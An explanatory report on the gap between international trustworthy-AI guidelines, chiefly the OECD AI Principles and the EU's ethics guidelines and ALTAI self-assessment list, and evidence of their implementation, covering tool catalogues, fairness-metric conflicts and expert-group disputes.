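# Gaps in international initiatives on trustworthy AI, from guidelines and law to their implementation

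## What trustworthy AI means and how a gap is measured

Trustworthy AI usually means artificial intelligence systems with properties that would justify relying on them, such as safety, fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. The phrase spread in 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, and an expert group appointed by the European Commission each published principles for it. Since then international bodies have added a United Nations recommendation, codes of conduct, technical standards, a treaty and a European law. Most of these texts come with a procedure for putting them into practice, such as a checklist, a company report, a country assessment or a certificate.

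A gap is a difference between what a guideline or law prescribes and what anyone can show to have happened. A company may do everything the text recommends and leave no trace that an outsider could inspect. This gap in the evidence is easy to mistake for a gap in conduct, which may not exist.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Philosophers and psychologists agree at least that trust is an attitude one party holds towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of that other party, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on programmers' tools. People can therefore trust someone or something untrustworthy, or distrust what is trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of each in her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. Investors entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused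 a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease.

Opinion polls measure only the attitude. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Such figures are easy to collect, but they don't show whether a particular doctor is honest. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. On this view, audits and similar checks are worth having only if they supply evidence of trustworthiness, and they often don't. O'Neill points out that public trust fell during two or three decades of increasingly elaborate accountability, and complains of box-ticking in which "people are watching the boxes and not the patient".

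*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes the distinction more exact for AI. It defines trust as a user's belief that a system will keep to some contract, written or unwritten, when the user stands to lose if it does not. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is able to keep it. Trust is warranted only if it rests on that ability, rather than on something else such as a pleasant interface. The paper also requires the contract to be explicit. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but an explanation reveals that its correct answers cluster in one group of applicants. A loan officer can sensibly rely on the model for that group and ignore it for the rest. We can therefore judge whether the model is trustworthy only after specifying what it is trusted to do and for whom.

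Official definitions of trustworthy AI leave much for the reader to specify. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Good behaviour that nobody can verify would therefore not qualify, but the definition does not settle whose expectations count. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead lists seven characteristics. A system should do its intended job consistently, avoid endangering people, withstand attacks and recover from failures, protect privacy, treat people fairly by keeping harmful bias in check, have understandable workings and outputs, and be open enough to inspection that someone can be held to account for it. These characteristics can conflict. For example,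 techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which may then affect fairness. *The Journey to Trustworthy AI* (Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain, 2024) compared the lists of NIST, the OECD, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and the engineers' association IEEE. It concluded that the term has no concrete definition and that each body emphasises what suits its own mission.

### The values on which most texts agree

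The lists overlap a good deal. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI, most of them less than three years old, and coded their contents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, avoidance of harm (including safety and security) and responsibility or accountability in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The sample leaned heavily towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34 documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

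*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) sorted a similar body of texts into eight themes. These include the same five values, along with others such as human control of technology. Most later international texts contain some version of the five values that the two reviews share.

Jobin and colleagues found that the documents agreed on words but differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out. For transparency, some texts called for developers to disclose source code, others the data they used or the system's limitations, and others only the fact that AI was in use. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to propose audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Few texts defined accountability, and those that named an accountable party differed on whether it was developers, designers, "institutions"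 or "industry". Some recommendations also conflicted. For example, larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but they are hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data.

Guidelines called for proof much less often than they named principles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 22 guidelines value by value. Privacy and fairness each appeared in 17, while certification of AI products, one of the few items that would involve checking, appeared in four.

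### Kinds of instrument, and whom they bind

A principle acquires force from the kind of text that contains it. Five kinds matter here.

| Instrument | What it is | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | A text that recommends conduct | Nobody in law; governments that endorse it take on a political obligation |
| Voluntary commitment | A public promise about one's own conduct | Whoever makes the promise, mainly through reputation |
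| Technical standard | An agreed specification for a product, a process or an organisation | Whoever adopts it, unless a contract or a law requires more |
| Treaty | An agreement between states or international organisations | Parties that ratify it, once it is in force; companies only through domestic law |
| Statute | A law that a legislature passes | Everyone within its scope, companies included |

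The boundary between voluntary and binding instruments is not always firm. European harmonised standards are voluntary, for instance, but a company that follows one gains a legal advantage under the law that the standard supports. Titles also don't reliably show whether an instrument is binding. NIST's "framework" is a voluntary manual, while the Council of Europe's "framework convention" is a treaty. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a paper on AI governance, points out more generally that the same term can be used for either voluntary guidance or a binding duty.

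Guidelines and standards can influence organisations without having legal force. In a survey reported in Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, 36% of organisations said that ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary management standard, had influenced their responsible-AI practices, and 33% named NIST's framework. For comparison, 60% named the EU's data protection law, which is binding. These figures are self-reported, so they show little more than that organisations know about the texts.

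### The first global count

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, made the first attempt to analyse the gap worldwide. They went through more than 350 reports and websites and kept 100, published between 2016 and 2022, that contained principles or some means of applying them. The principles came from 29 countries. Using search patterns in Microsoft Excel, they recorded 521 occurrences of 33 keywords such as "fairness" and "transparency". From the same material they extracted what they called implementations, 121 in all, from 14 countries:

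| Type of implementation | Number |
|---|---|
| Software tools | 28 |
| Guidelines | 26 |
| Regulations and laws | 20 |
| Algorithmic assessments | 16 |
| Training courses | 10 |
| Standards | 8 |
| Governance documents | 7 |
| Checklists | 6 |

They compared the implementations with the principles and identified five gaps. Most of the software dealt with fairness and bias, a few tools covered explainability, security or privacy, and they found none for principles such as accountability and sustainability. Standards rarely gave step-by-step instructions. Courses taught what AI ethics is but seldom how to apply it during development. Corporate governance documents did little to bring the principles into supervision and auditing. None of the material dealt with artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with roughly the full range of human abilities. One cause they listed was a lack of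 metrics. Researchers had proposed some for fairness, privacy and robustness, but these did not capture the principles well.

That last observation has held up better than the numbers, because the inventory is loose. Its 26 guidelines include two studies of guidelines, the reviews by Jobin and colleagues and by Hagendorff. Its laws go back to the US Privacy Act of 1974. It counts the checklist tool Deon twice, as a checklist and as software, and its 29 countries include both the Netherlands and Amsterdam.

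Keyword counting records only that a word occurs, so a one-line promise to be fair scores the same as a definition of fairness with a test attached. The United States leads with 167 of the 521 hits, which may largely reflect how many American companies and institutes publish such documents. The method can also miss what a text contains. Tidjon and Khomh list the same five headings for the OECD and for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, yet report privacy as missing only from the OECD's principles, which do mention it in the text below the heading. Tidjon and Khomh acknowledge that they worked by hand and may have overlooked material. Totals in this field also depend on how widely a study searches. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published the same year as their study, put the number of AI policy recommendations, guidelines and strategy reports at over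 600.

### Why a count cannot show improvement

Even a perfect inventory would not show whether AI systems had become more trustworthy. One of the 28 software tools is AI Fairness 360, an IBM toolkit for detecting and reducing bias. It can make a bank's loan model fairer only if a developer at the bank knows about it, uses it, picks a measure of fairness that suits the case, acts on an unwelcome result, and repeats the exercise when the model changes. The developer has to choose a measure because, as Nasr-Azadani and Chatelain note, no system can satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once. A count of tools does not show whether any of these steps happened. To show improvement, somebody would have to measure the same property in comparable systems before and after, and rule out other reasons for the change.

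Almost nobody has done this. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left measuring "bottom-line improvements" in trustworthiness from the institute's own framework to future work. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) found little evidence that ethics documents had changed the design of AI systems, and cited surveys in which developers understood at least some of the ethical issues but felt pressure to put performance first. More documents could even come with less accountability. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, relays a warning from several scholars that companies can publish an ethics statement instead of submitting to real scrutiny.

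Some newer studies measure implementation more directly. One, cited in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, searched public records for proof that US federal bodies had met each of 45 AI requirements set by law or policy. It could verify fewer than 40%. Agencies may have met others without publishing anything, but the study uses the right unit of measurement, a single obligation and the evidence that it was met. The second edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries using data up to September 2025, found evidence that governance measures had been implemented in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the Global South, as Financial Nigeria reported.

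Figures on how companies govern AI depend on what the survey asks. In the Stanford HAI survey, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* summarises a study of 3,000 companies, in which 44% had an AI strategy but only 10% had publicly committed to a governance framework. Having a policy is less demanding than publicly committing to a framework, and neither shows how a company's systems behave.

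### Five questions for each case

A single percentage also hides where things went wrong. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) found that ethical concerns can weaken or disappear at several different moments in a project, and that each calls for a different remedy. Five questions help to locate the loss in any particular initiative:

1. What does the text ask for, and of whom?
2. What process puts it into practice?
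3. What evidence of compliance exists?
4. Who checks that evidence?
5. What follows if someone ignores the text?

The fourth question separates self-assessment, in which an organisation checks itself, from verification, in which someone independent checks its claims. A bank that completes a fairness checklist for its own loan model has followed a process and produced some evidence. But if the bank just files the checklist away, no outsider has tested the answers, and the bank faces no penalty for a false one. The checklist is much more useful to a person whom the model has refused a loan if a regulator can demand it, test the model and fine the bank.

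## The OECD AI Principles and the tools meant to apply them

The OECD AI Principles are the first intergovernmental standard on artificial intelligence. Forty-two countries adopted them in May 2019, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported. These were the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. A month later, G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the same text.

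The OECD AI Principles are set out in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD updated the text's definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised much of the rest in May 2024. When it announced the second revision, the OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union.

### What the Recommendation asks

The first half addresses "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in developing, deploying or operating a system. It gives them five principles:

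| Principle | Main demands since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Aim for outcomes that benefit people and the planet, such as less inequality and a protected environment |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Respect these throughout a system's life, with safeguards such as human oversight |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, explain outputs where feasible, and let those harmed challenge them |
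| Robustness, security and safety | Make systems work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and make sure people can override, repair or retire them |
| Accountability | Keep track of data, processes and decisions, and manage risks in every phase |

Many of the demands in the OECD Recommendation have qualifiers. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, for example, the bank should explain the data and logic behind the refusal "where feasible and useful", and give the applicant enough information, "appropriate to the context", to contest it. The Recommendation does not settle who decides what is feasible or how much information is enough, so a bank can claim to follow it whether it offers one line or a full breakdown.

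The 2024 revision was largely a response to generative AI. It added provisions on misinformation, deliberate and accidental misuse, and the ability to override a misbehaving system. It also explicitly included environmental sustainability and moved record-keeping and risk management under the accountability principle.

In the second half, the OECD advises governments to invest in AI research, build up shared data and computing infrastructure, adapt their rules and allow controlled testing, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. Much of this is industrial policy that a country wanting an AI industry might pursue anyway. The advice on international cooperation includes gathering evidence on whether the principles are being put into practice.

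The OECD AI Principles are part of a Recommendation, which is not legally binding. The OECD can adopt Decisions that legally bind its members, but it chose a Recommendation, which it describes as a political commitment that adherents "will do their best" to carry out. The adherents are governments and the EU, so companies have not made this commitment. The Recommendation provides no penalties. It requires an OECD committee to report on implementation, but the next report is not due until 2029, and later ones may come ten years apart.

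### Counting policies

Between those reports, the OECD surveys governments twice a year, inviting national officials to describe their AI policies. The answers go into a public database, now called the policy navigator, which covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations.

The database was the main source for the OECD's 2024 report to its Council. In January 2024 it held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Of these, 850 came from the EU and the 46 countries that adhered to the Recommendation at the time. Forty-one of those countries had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries worldwide had one in 2017. The report concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation.

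That conclusion is generous, because an entry shows only that a government has reported a policy. Under inclusive growth, an OECD overview of how countries apply each principle lists a German programme on AI in the performing arts and a Turkish project to detect breast cancer. Both may be worthwhile, but neither makes a loan model fairer. According to the overview, governments had mostly issued non-binding guidelines on fairness and human rights, and only some had developed human rights impact assessments or quality seals. Few countries had set up bodies to monitor and evaluate their strategies.

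In December 2023, the OECD sent governments a questionnaire about its AI Principles. Most reported benefits from adhering to them, such as a foundation for national policy. Those that reported difficulties said mainly that the principles were so broad that officials struggled to turn them into practical measures. Some asked for detailed guidelines, and several wanted technical standards and certification.

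The OECD (2026) has since introduced the OECD.AI Index, which it presents as a way to track progress in implementing the Recommendation. According to the technical paper, the index's 28 indicators follow the five policy areas in the second half of the Recommendation. A country could therefore raise its score by spending more on research, without any change in how its companies treat the five principles.

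### Guidance for companies

For companies, the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *OECD Publishes Responsible AI Due Diligence Guidance for Multinational Enterprise*, it addresses multinationals that supply inputs for AI, take part in building or running it, or use it in their own business, in any sector. Due diligence here means looking for the harm a business might do and dealing with it. The OECD sets out six steps, which the bank with the loan model might apply as follows:

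1. Write responsible conduct into its policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess harms, for instance whether the model rejects creditworthy people from one district.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce those harms.
4. Track whether the measures have worked.
5. Communicate what it has done.
6. Help put things right where appropriate, perhaps by reconsidering the rejected applications.

The OECD believes that existing frameworks for managing AI risk already cover much of this, but that they cover consultation with the people affected and remedy less thoroughly. The gap on remedy matters to the rejected applicants because a bank can fix its model and still leave them without a loan.

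The OECD calls the guidance "internationally agreed" and "government-backed", but it rests on voluntary standards for multinationals and creates no new legal duty. The steps come with practical examples, which the OECD says are not an exhaustive checklist and will not suit every situation. This flexibility is sensible for a text that covers both chip suppliers and banks, but it makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has fallen short. The company reports on its own work in step five, and no step requires it to have that report checked.

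OECD Watch, a civil society network, spent two years lobbying over the text of the guidance. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticises the guidance for failing to identify the many risks of AI to people and the environment, though it calls the guidance useful. AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), from the Australian contact point for the OECD's company guidelines, said that an online tool for comparing the guidance with national frameworks would follow in mid-2026. The guidance was published less than a year ago, so it is too early to judge whether companies behave differently.

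### An open catalogue

In 2023, the OECD launched its public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, its most direct answer to the complaint about vague principles. The catalogue defines a tool as almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy, from software to staff workshops. It sorts tools into three types. Technical tools are mostly software, procedural tools guide how an organisation works, and educational tools train people.

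Anyone can submit an entry, including the company that sells the product. The OECD also automatically retrieves popular projects related to each principle from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. ChatGPT labels these projects by principle, purpose, stage of development and intended user, and the labels are then reviewed. The OECD removes entries that nobody has updated for two years.

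It is less clear whether anyone checks that the tools work. The OECD explains on the catalogue's page that its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but in a disclaimer at the foot of the same page it describes the tools as "not vetted or endorsed". It also states elsewhere that it does not independently verify what contributors write. The safest reading is that staff screen entries but do not test the products.

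Recent additions show how wide a range of entries the OECD accepts. In June 2026 it listed Amazon Nova Premier, which is itself an AI model, with a note that it had been evaluated under Amazon's own safety framework. Another entry from that month, FlowMS, analyses meter readings to save water in Amazon's buildings. GovAI, the Australian government's internal AI platform, appears twice, once as an educational tool and once as a technical one.

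A listing can still be mistaken for an endorsement. When Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software and audits, announced that the OECD had accepted several of its products, it introduced them as "approved tools". The OECD states in its disclosures that inclusion is neither an endorsement nor a recommendation, but a customer who reads only the announcement would not know that.

### What 938 tools cover

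Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, used the catalogue to see which principles had practical support. On 17 July 2025 it listed 938 tools. Only 24 of them, under 3%, were trust or quality marks (labels or certificates for AI that meets set criteria).

Transparency was the most common objective, followed by fairness and robustness, the ability of a system to keep working properly in difficult conditions. Far fewer tools dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. The three types of tool differed somewhat in emphasis:

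| Type | Examples | Most frequent objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Software libraries, testing platforms | Transparency, robustness, fairness |
| Procedural | Checklists, policy templates, documentation standards | Transparency, fairness, privacy |
| Educational (the rarest type) | Courses, training programmes, guides | Transparency, privacy, fairness, human control |

The low count for explainability is surprising because the OECD puts it in the same principle as transparency. Papademas and colleagues suggest that organisations find it easier to release information about a system than to make its decisions understandable. For example, a bank can quickly publish a description of its training data, but researchers are still working out how to explain why a complex model refused a particular applicant.

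The marks most often covered testing and validation, then operation and monitoring, and much less often the earlier stages of planning, design or data collection. Papademas and colleagues see this as a weakness, since biased data are harder and more expensive to correct once a model depends on them. They would like marks to require an impact assessment before development starts, but concede that someone must first write design standards that an assessor can verify. Some of the imbalance may arise because certification usually needs a finished product to inspect.

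The marks mainly targeted data scientists, developers and business leaders, and rarely regulators or other public bodies. Papademas and colleagues conclude that companies use the marks to regulate themselves. The data do not establish this, because a mark that depends on a strict outside audit would also list developers as its users. Settling the question would require checking who awards each of the 24 marks and on what evidence.

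Papademas and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used the OECD's categories without recoding any entries, and they describe only this one catalogue, whose selection biases could be large. The automatic search brings in popular code but not courses, so it would make educational tools look rare even if they were common. Still, Tidjon and Khomh's manually compiled inventory showed a similar imbalance, so the general pattern is probably real, even if its exact size is unreliable.

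A larger count would not always indicate progress either. FlowMS helps with sustainability by saving water, but it does not address the energy that AI models consume. The AI Energy Score, also added in June 2026, rates models on their energy efficiency. Both could count equally in a tally by objective.

### Whether the tools work

The most detailed evidence on the quality of these tools comes from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed tools that governments and international bodies publish or recommend for putting AI principles into practice. They looked for three measures that other researchers had already criticised and found at least one in more than 38% of the tools. According to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*, that figure is based on 18 tools, so seven contained at least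 one of the measures.

One of the three is the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 US hiring guidelines. If an employer selects 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below four-fifths and so counts as evidence of adverse impact under the rule. US officials use this as a first check, and the head of the federal equal employment agency warned in 2023 that smaller differences can also be discriminatory. Programmers have nonetheless built the 80% threshold into fairness software, which people also use outside hiring and outside the United States, where the threshold has no particular legal meaning.

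The other two, SHAP and LIME, are methods for explaining a model's output. SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs that produced it. In a model of Californian house prices, for example, it might assign +0.92 to local income and −0.22 to the age of the houses. LIME takes random samples around a case and uses them to build a simpler model that approximates the original there. Both can mislead when the original model is complex. LIME can also give a different explanation when run again on the same case, which would be a problem for a bank that had to justify a refusal.

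Kaye and Dixon counted nine entries in the OECD's catalogue that used SHAP, three that used LIME and three that used the four-fifths rule. IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 is one product that includes the rule.

However, the 38% is not a failure rate, because it includes tools that merely mention one of the measures, and Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that specialists disagree about how well the measures work in practice. SHAP can give developers useful clues about a model if they understand its scores. In one survey that Kaye and Dixon cite, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores represented, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. This is a problem for a catalogue that selects software from GitHub by popularity.

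Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, told the journalist Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, that the organisation agreed with the critics' concerns but could not vet every tool and endorsed none. It was working on a way for people to report problems with an entry. Of the critics, Dixon had belonged to the expert group that drafted the Principles and had helped create the catalogue, and Kaye sat on one of the OECD's expert groups.

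Kaye and Dixon propose making each entry more like the leaflet in a packet of medicine, stating what the tool is for, where not to use it, what tests have shown and who paid for it. This would help a careful buyer, but somebody would still have to run the tests.

Buyers can also do part of the work themselves. Chile's 2022 rules for public purchases of AI require agencies to evaluate both the system and the fairness measure, and let the agency rather than the seller choose the measure. But the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance Tools* reports that people inside the Chilean government were unsure how to weigh a discriminatory impact against a supplier's price, a question that can't be resolved with a fairness metric.

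Evidence of the tools' effects is still missing, since neither Kaye and Dixon nor Papademas and colleagues compared AI systems before and after a tool was used on them.

### Borrowed definitions

The best case for the Principles is that laws and policies have borrowed from them. The OECD defines an AI system, roughly, as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. According to the OECD's 2024 report, both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty adopted this definition. NIST's framework uses the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their national strategies draw on the Principles.

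Agreement on a shared definition is an achievement. A definition determines which products a law covers, and a company that sells in several markets saves trouble if they all use the same one. But a legislature could copy the definition word for word and still require nothing that the Principles recommend. The duties in the EU's law, for example, come from its own articles.

It is also hard to tell how much of this the OECD caused. Governments had growing reasons to write AI strategies after 2019 regardless of the OECD, and much of the evidence for its influence comes from what adherents told it about themselves. Other international processes also influenced the OECD. When it revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, it replaced "real" with "physical", partly to match them.

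Kaye and Dixon see an encouraging precedent in the OECD's 1980 privacy principles, which restated a set of American principles on personal data and became the basis of many countries' privacy laws. The principles did not call for privacy agencies, but countries found they needed agencies to enforce the rules and set them up. By that comparison, the AI Principles have done what a recommendation can do, and protecting the loan applicant depends on what national laws and regulators add.

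## The EU ethics guidelines and their self-assessment list

An expert group appointed by the European Commission published the non-binding Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its Principles. The guidelines are meant for organisations that develop, deploy, buy or use AI. In July 2020 the group added a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), that organisations can use to examine their own systems. The same experts wrote both the principles and the tool, whereas the OECD's catalogue mostly collects other people's tools.

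The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group published a draft of the guidelines that December and received more than 500 comments, according to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

### Three components, four principles, seven requirements

The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A tool that screens CVs, for example, might break no law and run reliably but still treat some applicants unfairly. Robustness is both technical and social, because a well-meant system can still do harm in a setting its developers misjudged.

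The ethical part consists of four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can understand how a system reaches its results. The experts turned these into seven more practical requirements. For example, human oversight follows from respect for autonomy, and privacy follows from prevention of harm. The last column of the table paraphrases one question from the 2020 checklist for each requirement.

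| Requirement | What it means | A question from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and supervise the system | Could users come to rely on it too much? |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback if it fails | Did you have people attack it as a test? |
| Privacy and data governance | The organisation protects personal data and controls data quality and access | Did you use personal data to train it? |
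| Transparency | People know they are dealing with AI, and the organisation can trace and explain decisions | Can you trace which data led to a decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone | Did you consider other definitions of fairness? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits society and does little environmental damage | Did you consult the workers it affects? |
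| Accountability | Someone answers for the results, and people who are harmed can obtain redress | Could an independent third party audit it? |

### From the pilot to the final list

The guidelines contained a first version of the checklist. Between 26 June and 1 December 2019 the Commission invited anyone interested to try it, and more than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. They could fill in a technical or non-technical online questionnaire, or post comments and examples on the Commission's AI Alliance forum. The experts also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies.

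The High-Level Expert Group on AI's website for the list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, names feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules as areas that needed work. The experts shortened the list, removed duplicate questions and let users skip questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant. They also separated legal obligations from recommendations, because without that distinction a company might treat a duty under data protection law as optional.

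The final version of the self-assessment list also has fewer adjectives that are open to interpretation, but some remain. It still has questions about "adequate" logging practices and a "proper procedure" for results in which the system has little confidence, and each company decides for itself what is adequate or proper.

The pilot collected opinions on the list and did not measure its effect on any AI system.

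### How a team answers, and what comes out

Suppose a company wants to assess the CV-screening tool it has built. Before using the list, it should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers matters such as whether the tool could discriminate by sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. It then assembles a team. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) recommends a mix of developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement staff and the people who will work with the system, in this case recruiters. The team can also include people from outside the company.

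Many questions come in pairs, one about a risk and one about the response to it. For example, the team might first consider whether recruiters could start accepting the tool's scores without reading the CVs. If so, the team has to state whether the company has procedures to prevent this. The team may leave out questions that do not suit the tool and add its own. When two requirements conflict, it should weigh them openly and document its reasons.

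The published assessment list has no points system or pass mark. The team ends up with its own answers and, if it has been candid, a list of measures the company still needs to take. This can be useful because a developer who has thought hard about accuracy may never have considered how a rejected applicant would report a mistake. Working through the questions brings this to the developer's attention while there is still time to act.

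The answers are weak evidence for anyone outside the company. One question is whether the team "considered" a mechanism for involving a wide range of stakeholders, and a company that considered one and rejected it can truthfully answer yes. Another is whether independent third parties could audit the system, not whether any have. The company chooses the team, picks the questions and keeps the answers, and no regulator receives them. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements, and its members disclaim liability for anyone's reliance on the results. Because companies do not have to report that they have used the list, researchers have no register from which to count them or compare their answers with how their systems behave.

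### One principle and two incompatible tests

Even a diligent and honest team can get stuck on the fairness questions. The list's glossary describes fairness as an ideal of equal treatment "between individuals or between groups of individuals". Simple arithmetic shows that a team may have to choose between the two, but the glossary doesn't make this clear.

In a hypothetical case, the tool screens 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. Of these, 500 in group A and 300 in group B are qualified, and the tool identifies them without error. The employer can interview 800 people.

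One option is to invite all the qualified applicants and no one else. The selection rates are then 50% for group A and 30% for group B. Their ratio is 0.6, well below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, even though every qualified person gets an interview.

The employer could instead invite the best 40% of each group, again 800 people in total. The ratio is now a perfect 1. But group A has 500 qualified applicants for 400 places, so the tool turns away 100 of them, while in group B it invites all 300 qualified applicants and 100 unqualified ones.

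| | Invite exactly the qualified | Invite 40% of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Invited from group A | 500 | 400 |
| Invited from group B | 300 | 400 |
| Ratio of selection rates (B to A) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Qualified applicants turned away | 0 | 100, all from group A |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 0 | 100, all from group B |
| A qualified applicant's chance of an interview | 100% in both groups | 80% in A, 100% in B |

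A better algorithm would not remove the conflict. If the tool invites the same share *T* of qualified applicants in both groups, and the same share *F* of unqualified ones, the selection rate is 0.5*T* + 0.5*F* in group A and 0.3*T* + 0.7*F* in group B. The difference is 0.2(*T* − *F*), which is zero only if the tool invites unqualified applicants at the same rate as qualified ones, as a random draw would.

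Aiming for four-fifths rather than exact equality reduces the conflict, but the ratio reaches 0.8 only if *F* is at least a third of *T*. An employer that interviewed all 800 qualified applicants would therefore also have to interview at least 400 of the 1,200 unqualified ones.

These numbers alone don't show which option is fairer. If "qualified" means holding a licence that the law requires for the job, inviting 100 people without one wastes their time. If it means resembling the people the company hired in the past, the figure of 300 may itself result from discrimination, and inviting only the "qualified" would repeat that discrimination.

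The checklist has questions on whether the team considered other definitions of fairness, consulted the affected communities and measured fairness by the definition it chose. The company could answer yes to all three under either option. The experts had a good reason not to impose one definition, since the list has to cover chatbots and medical devices as well as recruitment. But even if the company published the completed checklist, a rejected but qualified applicant from group A would learn nothing from it unless the team had also recorded which definition it used and the figures.

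### Metzinger's criticism

The best-known criticism of the guidelines came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had helped write them. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". Papademas and colleagues were still citing the remark in 2026.

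The charge of deliberate vagueness rests mainly on what happened to the "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group assigned Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draft them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI that conceals that it is AI. The final text uses neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refers instead to tensions between principles, which organisations should weigh and document.

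Metzinger blamed the industry members. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, agreed and said the head of the technology lobby group Digitaleurope in particular had brought about the deletion. Digitaleurope's head declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

Industry certainly had enough members to obstruct, because the group was aiming for consensus and a determined minority could have kept something out. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers among the 52. Klöver and Fanta count 26 for industry, exactly half, by including lobby associations. The digital rights organisation Access Now wrote of a majority of business representatives, which is slightly more than either count shows.

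At least one deletion followed pressure from academics rather than companies. An early text had a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control or develop consciousness. The group removed it after two of its members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw. Only a footnote recording the disagreement remains. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result. This does not independently confirm Metzinger's view, because Haggstrom had worked with him on passages that the group did not use.

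Metzinger also accused the group of using words like "traceability" and "auditability" to gloss over the problem of explaining AI decisions. The checklist partly supports this, since it lists traceability and auditability among the measures to fall back on when nobody can explain why a model produced a result. For a rejected job applicant, these are poor substitutes for an explanation, because a log can show which data and model version led to the rejection without showing the reason for it. But the group also states in the checklist that an explanation is not always possible, so it was not hiding the problem by 2020.

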